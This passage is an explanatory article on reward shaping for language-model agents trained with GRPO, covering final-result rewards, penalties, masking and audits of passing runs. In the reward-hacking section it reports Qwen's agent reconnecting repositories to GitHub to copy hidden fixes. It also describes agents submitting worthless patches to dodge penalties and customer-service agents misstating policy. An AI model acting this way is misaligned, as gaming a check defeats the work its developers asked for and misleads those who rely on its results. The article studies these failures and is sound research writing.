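# Reward shaping for multi-turn AI agents: final-result rewards and penalties for unfinished or poorly conducted work

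## How a language-model agent is trained on a final reward

Reward shaping means adding penalties or bonuses to the score used to train a reinforcement-learning system, so that the score covers more than the final result. Developers of language-model agents use it to discourage unfinished attempts, commands that do not run, forbidden actions and needless length.

A language-model agent is a large language model with access to tools. It can open files, run commands or query an online service, and the results are added to the text it reads before its next response. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a procedure gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. A model answering a maths question is scored after one response, but an agent may write dozens of responses before it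 is scored. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across nine simulated applications. Its attempts averaged 42.5 responses and about 11,000 tokens (word fragments), and each attempt received a single reward of 1 or 0.

### One coding task, from prompt to verdict

Much of this training uses software repair, because a test suite can check the result without a human reader. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns real commits, which are recorded changes to public code repositories, into tasks. Each commit supplies the problem statement, the code to work on and a set of tests that the agent never sees. The pipeline keeps a task only if the original developer's change passes the hidden tests and an empty change fails them. This check and some quality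 filters reduced roughly 236,000 commits to 30,000 to 60,000 tasks.

Suppose one such commit repaired a date parser that rejected 29 February. The training system starts a container, a disposable, isolated computing environment, with the broken code inside, and gives the model the bug report. The model's first response contains reasoning and a command that searches for the parser. A program called the harness runs the command and appends the output to the transcript. The response, including this tool call, and the resulting output make up one turn. Over the next turns the model opens the file, rewrites the faulty condition, runs a quick test, sees an error, and corrects a typo it just introduced.

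The agent then submits its work. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), it does this with an ordinary shell command that prints a fixed completion line followed by the patch, the list of changed lines. The patch goes into a fresh container, where the hidden tests run. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise. This automatic check is called the verifier. The model's own announcement that the job is done does not affect the reward. The pipeline that gathered terminal sessions for *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for maths and search, also ran a test script after each submission to get a verdict independent of the model's announcement.

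A trajectory, or rollout, is the complete attempt, from the prompt to the last turn. Pu and colleagues write it as a sequence $o = (a_1, e_1, a_2, e_2, \dots)$, where each $a$ is text the model wrote and each $e$ is text the environment returned. Under their reward, a trajectory that passes nineteen of twenty hidden tests gets 0, the same as one that passes none.

### How a trajectory can end

Many attempts end without a submission. The endings that matter for the reward are listed below, with the score each usually gets when only the final result counts.

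| Ending | What happens | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Submission, correct | The agent runs the finish command and the verifier accepts the result | 1 |
| Submission, wrong | The agent runs the finish command and the verifier rejects the result | 0 |
| Turn limit | The agent uses its last permitted turn without submitting | 0 |
| Token or context limit | The transcript outgrows the model's context window, or one response hits the output cap | 0 |
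| Timeout | The attempt runs past its allowance of clock time | 0 |
| Invalid call | The harness cannot execute what the model wrote; many harnesses return an error and carry on, others stop after repeated failures | 0 if the attempt stops there |
| Infrastructure fault | The container, a server or the verifier itself breaks down | No score |

An attempt is an unfinished trajectory if it reaches a limit on turns, tokens or time before the agent submits. Whether this happens depends on both the agent and the budget. Tang and colleagues allowed 60 turns and 65,536 tokens of context in training, to limit the cost of collecting many attempts. At evaluation they allowed 150 turns and twice the context. Some attempts that hit the limit in training would presumably have finished under the evaluation budget.

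Boundary cases also need rules. Tang and colleagues count a submission on the last permitted turn as complete. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the harness log to classify evaluation attempts. They counted any attempt interrupted by a limit or error as a failure, even if the verifier would have passed the files left behind.

Very different conduct can therefore earn a 0. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents in damaged environments, separates endings that the agent chooses, such as declaring the task complete or escalating to a human, from endings that the harness imposes when the budget runs out or the model keeps replying in text without calling a tool. An agent can fail by stopping too early, at the first error, or too late, after using all its turns.

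Infrastructure faults need separate treatment because the agent did not cause them, but they are hard to distinguish from the agent's own failures when it can run any code. Pu and colleagues give a 0 to an agent that writes an infinite loop or exhausts its own memory allowance. They remove a trajectory only when the server reports that it caused the crash, and they do this before computing any group statistics. Stabilising the servers made a large difference. Earlier runs levelled off near 47 per cent of tasks solved, while later runs with comparable recipes reached 73 to 74 per cent. That gap is as large as many published differences between training algorithms, though they could not tell how much of it came from fewer false failures and how much from fewer lost attempts.

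Other teams handle unknown rewards differently. Tang and colleagues discard every attempt at a task if any one of them has an unknown reward, while *ExecCritic* (2026), a system that trains an agent to write tests, drops only the affected attempt.

### Turning rewards into an update

A reward of 1 means little by itself, because every attempt at an easy task may earn it, leaving no difference between attempts to learn from. The most common remedy for agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. GRPO samples several trajectories for the same task, called a group, and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Older methods instead train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. Groups are usually smaller for agents, because their trajectories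 take far more compute. Tang and colleagues used 8 in their GRPO baseline, and Pu and colleagues used 32 in their AppWorld run.

For a group of $n$ trajectories with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the advantage of trajectory $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group differ. Take eight attempts at the date-parser task, of which two pass the hidden tests. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, about 0.43. Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73. Each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. The two positive values and the six negative ones cancel out, so the group as a whole pushes probability from the failures towards the successes.

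The algorithm then applies each trajectory's advantage to every token the model wrote in it. Leaving aside the safeguards that practical versions add, the update follows the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} M_{i,t}\, A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

$\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $t$ of trajectory $i$, given the task $q$ and everything earlier in the transcript. $M_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens the model generated and 0 for the rest, and $N$ is the number of tokens the model generated across the batch. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely in their context and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The safeguards mostly limit how far one update can move the model, either by capping the change in each token's probability or by penalizing distance from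 the starting model.

This formula treats every turn in a trajectory the same. If the attempt with the typo passed, the turn that introduced the typo gets +1.73, the same as the turn that fixed the leap-year condition. If another attempt found the right file immediately but then made a bad edit, the search still gets −0.58. Over many groups, some of this slowly evens out because useful turns appear more often in successful trajectories. But a harmless bad habit that appears equally often in successes and failures is neither consistently reinforced nor discouraged.

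When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update. The same happens when all eight pass. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which concerns software-repair agents, points out that this holds even when the attempts differ greatly in debugging quality. An added penalty can break the tie by giving the attempts different rewards.

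### Variations on the formula

Dividing by the standard deviation is common but contested. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that it weights tasks differently according to their difficulty, and proposes a version called Dr. GRPO that only subtracts the mean. In the example above, the advantages would then be +0.75 and −0.25. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, objects that the division amplifies a group split 7 to 1 relative to an evenly split one. The arithmetic supports this, since the division multiplies the raw differences by about 3.0 in a 7–1 group and by exactly 2 in a 4–4 group.

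Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that these variants all adjust the same quantity, the standard deviation of rewards within a group. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero. Among agent trainers, Pu and colleagues divide by the standard deviation, while Tang and colleagues and ExecCritic only subtract the mean. Poolside compares each trajectory's reward with the length-weighted average of the others in its group. If two of eight equally long trajectories succeeded, each success would score +0.86 and each failure −0.29. The signs are the same in all these versions but the sizes differ, so the same nominal penalty can have a different effect in different systems.

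Length also affects training through the averaging. The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses, so a failed response of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the discouragement per token that a failed response of 1,000 tokens gets. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* offers this as a partial explanation for why responses grow longer in training. Pu and colleagues avoid the problem by pooling all the model's tokens in the batch, as in the update given earlier. Their concern is that averaging each trajectory separately also dilutes the credit for long successes, including those in which the agent made a mistake and recovered.

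### Leaving tool output out of the loss

Much of an agent's transcript is text it did not write, such as file contents, error messages and test logs. The factor $M_{i,t}$ masks this text by removing it from the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The model still reads the text and its later choices depend on it, but training does not make the text more or less likely. Without the mask, a successful attempt at the date parser would also train the model to reproduce the source code it had opened, and a failed attempt would train it not to reproduce Python's error messages.

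The same rule applies to any other text the harness inserts. Tang and colleagues mask the hints and reminders that their harness adds during training. *FC-SWE* (2026), which gives the agent a second try after a failure, copies a record of the failed attempt into the new prompt. The copied text has zero weight in the loss, so the failed patch counts against the model only in the trajectory that produced it. Masking can also remove an entire trajectory from the loss, a common way to handle attempts that ran out of budget.

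### Rewards for results and rewards for conduct

An outcome-only reward depends on the verifier's verdict on the final result and on nothing else. A shaped reward adds penalties or bonuses for how the trajectory went. In its simplest form,

$$R(\tau) = V(\tau) - \lambda_1 c_1(\tau) - \lambda_2 c_2(\tau) - \dots$$

where $V(\tau)$ is the verdict on trajectory $\tau$, each $c$ records some unwanted event, such as reaching the turn limit, and each $\lambda$ sets its price. Some systems attach the charge to the tokens of the offending turn instead of the whole trajectory.

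These additions are meant to improve process quality, which is how well the agent conducted the work, apart from its result. It includes making valid tool calls, avoiding forbidden actions and not wasting turns. In the technical report on its coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen (2026) adds penalties for unfinished trajectories and malformed calls, for the usual reason that a correct final outcome does not guarantee good reasoning or tool use along the way.

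Reward hacking means earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. An outcome-only reward does not prevent it. Qwen's team had removed the links, branches and tags that might reveal a training repository's future fix. Later in training, the agent began reconnecting repositories to GitHub or downloading the commit history with other tools, which let it retrieve the fix. A copied patch passes the hidden tests and earns the full reward of 1, and the update then makes every step of the copying more likely.

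Developers who shape the reward argue that a final reward of only 1 or 0 leaves an agent free to work badly, and that penalties for bad conduct teach it to work better. Sceptics reply that an agent can learn to avoid the penalties without working any better, for instance by submitting a worthless patch just before the turn limit. Some sceptics, including Pu and colleagues, also argue that enough attempts per task make most of these additions to the reward unnecessary.

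## What a reward for the final result leaves unscored

Suppose one of the two successful attempts at the date-parser task took 40 turns, and 12 of its tool calls failed. The agent mistyped a file path and repeatedly passed the test runner an unsupported option. It still repaired the leap-year condition, so the verifier returned 1. With two successes in a group of eight, the attempt's advantage is +1.73, and the algorithm applies that value to every token the model wrote. The update therefore makes the mistyped path and the unsupported option more likely, as well as the repair.

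Whether failed calls become more common overall depends on the other seven attempts. Suppose all eight run for 40 turns and the second success also contains 12 failed calls. The 24 failed calls in the two successes contribute 24 × 1.73, or about +41.6, toward making failed calls more likely. If the six failures also average 12 failed calls each, they contribute about −41.6, and the effects cancel. If they average 8, the net effect is about +13.9 and the model learns to make more failed calls. If they average 16, it is about −13.9 and the model learns to make fewer. An outcome-only reward therefore discourages failed calls only to the extent that they are more common in failed attempts. They often are, but an agent that keeps trying commands until one works will make many failed calls and may also solve more tasks.

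Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, object that outcome-only rewards give the same feedback to trajectories whose intermediate work differs in validity. Any indirect correction these rewards provide also runs out as the agent improves, because once all eight attempts at a task pass, the reward on that task no longer changes the agent's habits, good or bad.

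### Extra turns cost nothing

The same reward can make trajectories longer. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, a study of models that use image tools, write the expected benefit of making a tool call as

$$\Delta_{\text{call}}(s) = P(\text{correct} \mid s, \text{call}) - P(\text{correct} \mid s, \text{abstain})$$

where $s$ is the attempt so far. The formula has no term for the cost of the call. If one more test run raises the chance of success from 60 to 61 per cent, it is worth 0.01 in expected reward, whether it takes a second or ten minutes. A pointless call is worth zero, so nothing discourages it either. An agent that runs the whole test suite five times before submitting loses reward only if it breaks something or hits a limit. In Qwen's software-repair training the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130, which Qwen's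 team took as a sign of a new ability to handle long tasks.

Some implementations add a further push through the way they average the loss. The original GRPO formula averages within each trajectory first:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in trajectory $i$, and the inner sum runs over those tokens. Each token has weight $A_i/(nL_i)$, compared with $A_i/N$ when the algorithm pools all the tokens.

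Take the group of eight again. Let one success and three failures have 4,000 model-written tokens each, and the other success and three failures 20,000 each, which makes 96,000 in total. The weights per token, in millionths, are:

| Attempt | Advantage | Averaged within each trajectory | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short success (4,000 tokens) | +1.73 | +54.1 | +18.0 |
| Long success (20,000 tokens) | +1.73 | +10.8 | +18.0 |
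| Short failure (4,000 tokens) | −0.58 | −18.0 | −6.0 |
| Long failure (20,000 tokens) | −0.58 | −3.6 | −6.0 |

Averaging within each trajectory gives each token in the long failure a fifth of the penalty that a token in the short failure gets. It reduces the credit for each token in a long success by the same factor. In this group the two effects cancel, because successes and failures have the same mix of lengths. They no longer cancel when the transcript shows how the attempt is going. A model can then learn to write briefly when the work is going well and at length when it is stuck, because making a failure longer reduces the penalty on each token.

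Pooling removes that incentive and gives long successes their full credit, as Pu and colleagues wanted, but it also credits poor conduct within them, such as the 12 failed calls in the 40-turn success. If that attempt is the long success in the table, pooling raises the weight on each of its tokens from 10.8 to 18.0.

### Audits of runs that passed

Several teams have scored how agents did the work in successful runs. In *AgentLens*, the largest of these audits for coding, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) collected 2,614 runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects. For each of the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs, they merged those runs into a map of known ways to solve the task. They then compared each run with a map built from other runs, checking which steps it covered and whether it moved sensibly from exploring to editing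 to testing.

Of 1,136 passing runs, 20.2 per cent were rated ideal, 69.1 per cent solid and 10.7 per cent "Lucky Passes", roughly meaning that the process looked more like that of a failed run. The rate of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. In the largest category, 42 of the 122 Lucky Passes, the agent kept trying similar edits until one worked. In another 41, it made a partial fix that the tests were too weak to catch. When a Lucky Pass contained blind retries, each episode wasted 11.4 steps on average, against 2.7 in an ideal run.

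The 10.7 per cent figure could be too high or too low. Sahoo and colleagues class 15 of the 122 as valid but unusual solutions, and without those the rate is 9.4 per cent. But they do not count behaviour as waste if it appears in the reference runs, so they miss any bad habit that most passing runs share. The score is also imprecise, separating passing from failing runs with an area under the curve of 0.766, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

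*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found much higher rates among customer-service agents, which must follow a written policy. It tested three models on τ-bench, where an agent handles airline or retail requests from a simulated customer. The benchmark scores the result, mainly the state of the database at the end. GPT-5 then read the full transcripts and checked six further conditions, such as whether the agent obeyed the policy, described it correctly and reported data accurately. Between 27 and 78 per cent of the successful runs broke at least one condition. In the retail tasks, requiring a run to meet all six lowered Mistral-Large-3's success rate from 68 to 16 per cent and GPT-5's from 79 to 58.

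A model judging transcripts can make mistakes, so Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes it had flagged and confirmed about 94 to 95 per cent of them. That check does not measure how many violations the judge missed. Many of the confirmed problems were in what the agent told the customer. For example, misstated policy made up 47.8 per cent of the violations by Kimi-K2-Thinking, and a penalty on tool calls would not apply to those. Cao and colleagues separately scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it avoided redundant and irrelevant calls. GPT-5 scored 0.98 in the retail tasks, while Kimi scored 0.76 in the airline tasks, where it kept repeating identical calls.

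The severity of violations matters as much as their number. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) built a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks transcripts against them. In 424 transcripts from three models on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the tool found violations that the benchmark's own score had missed. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly cancelled two duplicate flight bookings. The tool flagged the agent for telling the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments, and for not looking the bookings up again to confirm the cancellations. A simple count would treat these violations alike, even though the missing check could hurt a customer if a cancellation had silently failed and the comment seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

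These were evaluation runs of finished models, so they cannot show that outcome-only training caused the flaws. But every run would earn the full reward, so outcome-only training that sampled runs like these would reinforce the flaws. Success rates also don't reveal which agent has which habits. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) covers 143,209 coding runs and finds that agents with nearly the same success rate can work in reproducibly different ways.

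### Better answers without better tool use

More direct evidence about training comes from models that answer questions about images and can call a tool, for instance to zoom in on part of a picture. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two such models with the tool switched on and off at regular points during training. For example, if accuracy with the tool rises from 58 to 71 per cent while accuracy without it rises from 60 to 70, then 10 points of the 13-point gain would have come without any tool. The other 3 come from a change in the tool's effect, from lowering accuracy by 2 points to raising it by 1.

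They then split the tool's contribution into gains, where the model gets a question right only with the tool available, and harms, where having the tool makes it miss a question it could have answered alone. Across six benchmarks, most of the improvement came from the model getting better without the tool. The tool-related improvement came mainly from reducing harms, and the models made little progress at using the tool to fix their own failures. According to Cui and colleagues, tool use explained only 22 to 30 per cent of the improvement.

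Cui and colleagues trace the problem to shared credit. On some questions, success depends on how the reasoning happens to go, and looking at the image again makes no difference. If the model calls a tool during a successful attempt at such a question, the call gets the same positive advantage as the reasoning that produced the answer. Over enough of these questions, the model learns to make tool calls that don't help it answer.

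Their experiments show that accuracy can rise even when tools contribute little. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with tools for reading text, parsing charts and locating objects, and rewarded only correct answers. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score on six perception benchmarks to 78.8 per cent, from 76.2 after supervised training, but on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, having the tools available added just 0.6 points.

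They improved on this without changing the reward. Before training, they sorted questions by whether a tool's output helped, hurt or made no difference. During training, they kept adjusting the mix to favour questions where the output mattered. Average accuracy rose to 82.6 per cent, and the tools' contribution on OCRBench rose to 4.4 points. When they removed the questions where tools hurt, the model called a tool on 83.4 per cent of test questions instead of 45.2 per cent, and the tools lowered its OCRBench score by 3.5 points. Its average accuracy was still 80.2 per cent, better than ordinary GRPO, so accuracy alone would have suggested that the model had learned to use its tools.

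The result is evidence against outcome-only training as people usually run it, but it also weakens the case for shaping the reward, because choosing better questions fixed much of the problem. It is unclear whether this would also work for coding agents, because it is much harder to tell whether one of 40 shell commands changed an answer than whether one look at a chart did.

### When errors are part of good work

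An agent may also need a long attempt with many errors to solve a hard problem. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, describe two agents that each took 32 steps on the same bug in the astronomy library Astropy. One read the code first and, after a series of failed patches, got a test to pass. The other started patching at step one and stayed stuck in a loop of edits and errors. A penalty on failed calls or on length would lower the reward for both agents, even though the first was making progress.

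In general, a run's length is a poor guide to waste. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reported that failed coding runs were 12.6 to 82.5 per cent longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern for all 19 agents in their set of 9,374 runs. But agents fail more on hard tasks, and hard tasks take longer whether or not the agent succeeds. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task, the pattern reversed. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks.

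This does not prove that extra steps help, because the comparison within a task is between different agents, and the stronger agents may simply be more thorough. Each agent made only one attempt per task, so the data cannot show whether a given agent does better on a given task when it takes more steps. A GRPO group could show this, because it holds both the agent and the task fixed. How the agents used their steps was more informative than how many they took. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing code solved fewer tasks (a correlation of −0.78), and those that spent more of their steps on testing solved more (+0.50), though one agent solved 78 per cent of tasks with almost no testing.

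Separating waste from useful effort requires assessing what each call contributed. The simplest way is to label the calls. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) labels each call in 300 image-tool trajectories per model as redundant, off-goal, made with the wrong tool, ignored afterwards, or necessary and used. Under a scheme like this, a failed call could count as necessary if its error message listed the valid options and the agent then used one of them. A person or a model still has to judge which calls were necessary. Sahoo and colleagues avoid some of that judgement by comparing runs with known solutions, but they need several successes on a task first, which rules out the hardest tasks.

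Credit can also go to individual steps. Xu and colleagues check intermediate results one at a time. They record a failed step but still give credit to later steps that pass their checks.

The most convincing test of whether a tool call helped is to rerun the attempt without it. When sorting their questions, Cui and colleagues stop an attempt just before a tool's output arrives, then sample four continuations with the output and four without. They count the output as helpful if it raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. As a control, they ran the procedure with no tool output and got false positives in only 2.3 per cent of cases. A coding harness could do something similar by saving a copy of the container before each call.

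Four continuations can reveal only calls that change the chance of success a great deal. Most of the 12 failed calls in the 40-turn attempt probably changed it by about one percentage point, if at all, and detecting a change that small for a single call would take tens of thousands of continuations. Averaging over many calls of the same kind needs far less sampling. Cui and colleagues do this by category of question during training, which adds less than 4 per cent to the resources used for sampling.

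## How an added penalty changes the training update

Measuring what each tool call contributed takes a lot of work. It is easier to subtract a fixed penalty for events that a program can recognise, such as a malformed call or an attempt that runs out of turns. But the size of the penalty, say 0.1, only partly determines how strongly it affects training. The effect also depends on the rewards of the other attempts in the group, and on whether the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

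### Only differences within a group count

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, so a penalty changes the update only if some attempts incur more of it than others. If all eight attempts at the date-parser task contain a malformed call and each loses 0.1, the mean also falls by 0.1 and every advantage is unchanged. The agent then learns nothing about malformed calls from that group, however large the penalty.

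Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, a study of penalties for agents whose actions are hard to undo, put this into a formula. They write the reward of a trajectory as $R = O + \beta\Phi$, where $O$ is the outcome, $\Phi$ is a score for the process and $\beta$ is its weight. For a penalty, $\Phi$ could be minus the number of offences. The variance of the rewards in a group, which is the square of their standard deviation, is then

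$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

The last term contains the covariance between process score and success, which is positive if attempts with better process scores succeed more often and negative if they succeed less often.

When every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, $O$ does not vary, so the first and last terms are zero and an outcome-only reward produces no update. With a penalty, $\beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi)$ supplies the entire update. Bay and Yearick calculated from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 maths problems that 44 per cent of groups of eight attempts would be all correct or all wrong. The share for agents depends on the choice of tasks, and Poolside lowers it by dropping tasks that its starting model always or never solved.

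Li and Shi argue that penalties suit these groups better than rewards for progress do. Early in training, some attempts usually show the penalized behavior and others don't, whereas every attempt at a hard task may fail to make measurable progress. Their argument holds only if the penalized behavior is neither universal nor very rare.

### A 0.1 penalty among eight failures

Suppose all eight attempts fail and one of them loses 0.1 for a malformed call. The mean reward is −0.0125, and subtracting it leaves −0.0875 for the penalised attempt and +0.0125 for each of the others. The standard deviation is only about 0.033, so dividing by it turns these values into −2.65 and +0.38. The penalised attempt's value is more than four times as large in magnitude as the −0.58 that each failure got in the earlier group with two successes.

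A penalty of 0.001 would also give −2.65, and so would a penalty of 10. Since the outcome does not vary, the standard deviation of the rewards is $|\beta|$ times $s_\Phi$, the standard deviation of the process scores, and the weight cancels:

$$A_i = \frac{\beta(\Phi_i - \bar{\Phi})}{|\beta|\, s_\Phi} = \pm\frac{\Phi_i - \bar{\Phi}}{s_\Phi}$$

Only the sign of $\beta$ survives. A developer who picks a small coefficient to be cautious gets no caution from it in these groups.

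The coefficient does matter when outcomes are mixed. If two of the eight attempts succeed and one of the six failures carries the 0.1 penalty, the successes get +1.73, the clean failures −0.54 and the penalised failure −0.76. The gap between a clean failure and a penalised one is then 0.23, compared with 3.02 when all eight attempts fail and one is penalised. The same penalty therefore has about 13 times as much effect on a task that the agent cannot yet solve.

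Bay and Yearick's main result shows how far this moves the model. They proved that when each attempt either passes or fails, the GRPO update for a task is

$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-})$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the pass marks, and $\bar{s}_{+}$ and $\bar{s}_{-}$ are the average directions that would make the passing and failing attempts more likely. The algebra is the same if the two camps are clean and penalised attempts. For two successes in eight, $\sigma$ is 0.43. For one penalised attempt among eight failures it is 0.33. If the directions are of similar size, one malformed call moves the model about three quarters as far as two real successes do. Without the division the figure is about 6 per cent.

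The arithmetic is the same when all eight attempts pass. A correct repair with one malformed call gets an advantage of −2.65, and if the penalty applies to the whole trajectory, the algorithm makes both the repair and the call less likely.

Pu and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a lone success among $n$ attempts gets an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$, so one lucky trajectory dominates the group's update. A lone offence gets $-\sqrt{n-1}$, which would be −5.57 in their groups of 32.

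Whether this amplification does harm depends on the reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains models to recommend items, finds it nearly harmless when rewards are 0 or 1, because the standard deviation of a group of eight containing both rewards varies by a factor of at most 1.51. The range is far wider with fractional rewards, such as a pass-or-fail verdict with a 0.1 penalty added. If the reward for an item is the share of 40 responders who named it, a hit on an item that one responder named can get the same advantage as a hit on an item that all 40 named. One run with fractional rewards broke down after about 850 steps, when its measured distance from the starting model jumped from 0.6 to 47. This was a worst case, since another model trained normally on fractional rewards once the recipe also controlled length.

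The problem is worse when rewards are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus an error. When the true values in a group are close together, the division magnifies mostly error. Dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers scored by a learned reward model, but made little difference with sparse, exact rewards. A penalty for a call that fails to parse is exact, so the division magnifies a real difference, though perhaps an unimportant one. If the penalty is based on another model's rating of the agent's conduct, the division also magnifies error in that rating.

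Poolside avoids the problem because its method does not do this division. In a group of eight equally long failures, its 0.1 penalty for a malformed call stays at −0.1, and the other seven attempts each get +0.014. The penalty is small compared with the +0.86 that each success gets when two of eight attempts succeed.

### Four ways to treat unfinished attempts

Now take a group with two successes, three wrong submissions and three unfinished attempts. A developer can score the unfinished attempts 0, like any other failure, or give them a negative score. The developer can also remove them before computing the mean and standard deviation, or mask them, which keeps their zeros in those statistics but leaves their tokens out of the loss. With division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

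| Treatment of unfinished attempts | Success | Wrong submission | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Score −0.5 | +1.61 | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| Remove from the group | +1.22 | −0.82 | No update |
| Mask, but count the zeros | +1.73 | −0.58 | No update |

Scoring unfinished attempts −0.5 instead of 0 discourages them about two thirds more. It has a larger effect on wrong submissions, whose advantage goes from −0.58 to −0.11, so the update barely discourages them. They still score 0, but the penalty lowers the group's mean from 0.25 to 0.06, which makes 0 close to average. Omitting the division by the standard deviation does not fix this, since the advantages are then +0.94 for correct submissions, −0.06 for wrong ones and −0.56 for unfinished attempts.

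If the penalty lowers the score for an unfinished attempt below −2/3, the group's mean score becomes negative and a wrong submission gets a positive advantage. At a score of −1, that advantage is +0.16. In a group with no successes, any penalty has this effect. With five wrong submissions and three unfinished attempts, each wrong submission gets +0.77, so the model learns to submit work that fails. In these groups, that may be a useful first step toward finishing tasks, or it may teach the agent to submit a worthless patch just before the limit, and the reward is the same in either case.

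Removing the unfinished attempts leaves a group of five with a success rate of 40 per cent instead of 25. Successes are more common in that group, so each one earns less credit, and each wrong submission is marked down more. If only wrong submissions had been left, the group would have produced no update.

Masking the unfinished attempts leaves the other advantages unchanged, but they no longer sum to zero. The two successes contribute a total of +3.46 and the three wrong submissions a total of −1.73, but the −1.73 from the unfinished attempts is gone. On balance, the update now makes the text that remains in the loss more likely, and nothing discourages running out of turns.

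The table gives the advantage per token, but unfinished attempts are often the longest in their group. When the algorithm pools all tokens, as in Pu and colleagues' work, three attempts that ran to the limit can supply most of the tokens in the group. The choice between scoring and masking them then affects more of the update than you would expect from three attempts in eight.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

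All these penalties can change which behaviour earns the most reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to add rewards without changing which behaviour earns the most. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself.

Klassen's lecture slides on the policy invariance theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the problem with a bicycle. The rider loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the rider gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and earns the most by never reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a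 simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The remedy is to charge for losing ground exactly what the agent earned for gaining it. Ng and colleagues assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

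Here $\Phi$ scores a single state, whereas in Li and Shi's formula it scored a whole trajectory. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential that rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, riding a step forward adds 3, riding a step back subtracts 3, and riding a full loop adds zero in total.

To see why this preserves the best policy, let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the most reward an agent can expect to collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each potential that the agent gains on reaching a state, it gives back on leaving. All that remains is the potential of the state where it started, so the new value is

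$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The subtracted term does not depend on the action $a$, so every action available in a state loses the same amount and the best action stays the same. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment.

The same cancellation makes potentials useless in ordinary GRPO. According to Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, nearly all training of language models sets $\gamma$ to 1. Over a trajectory of $T$ turns the added rewards then sum to

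$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

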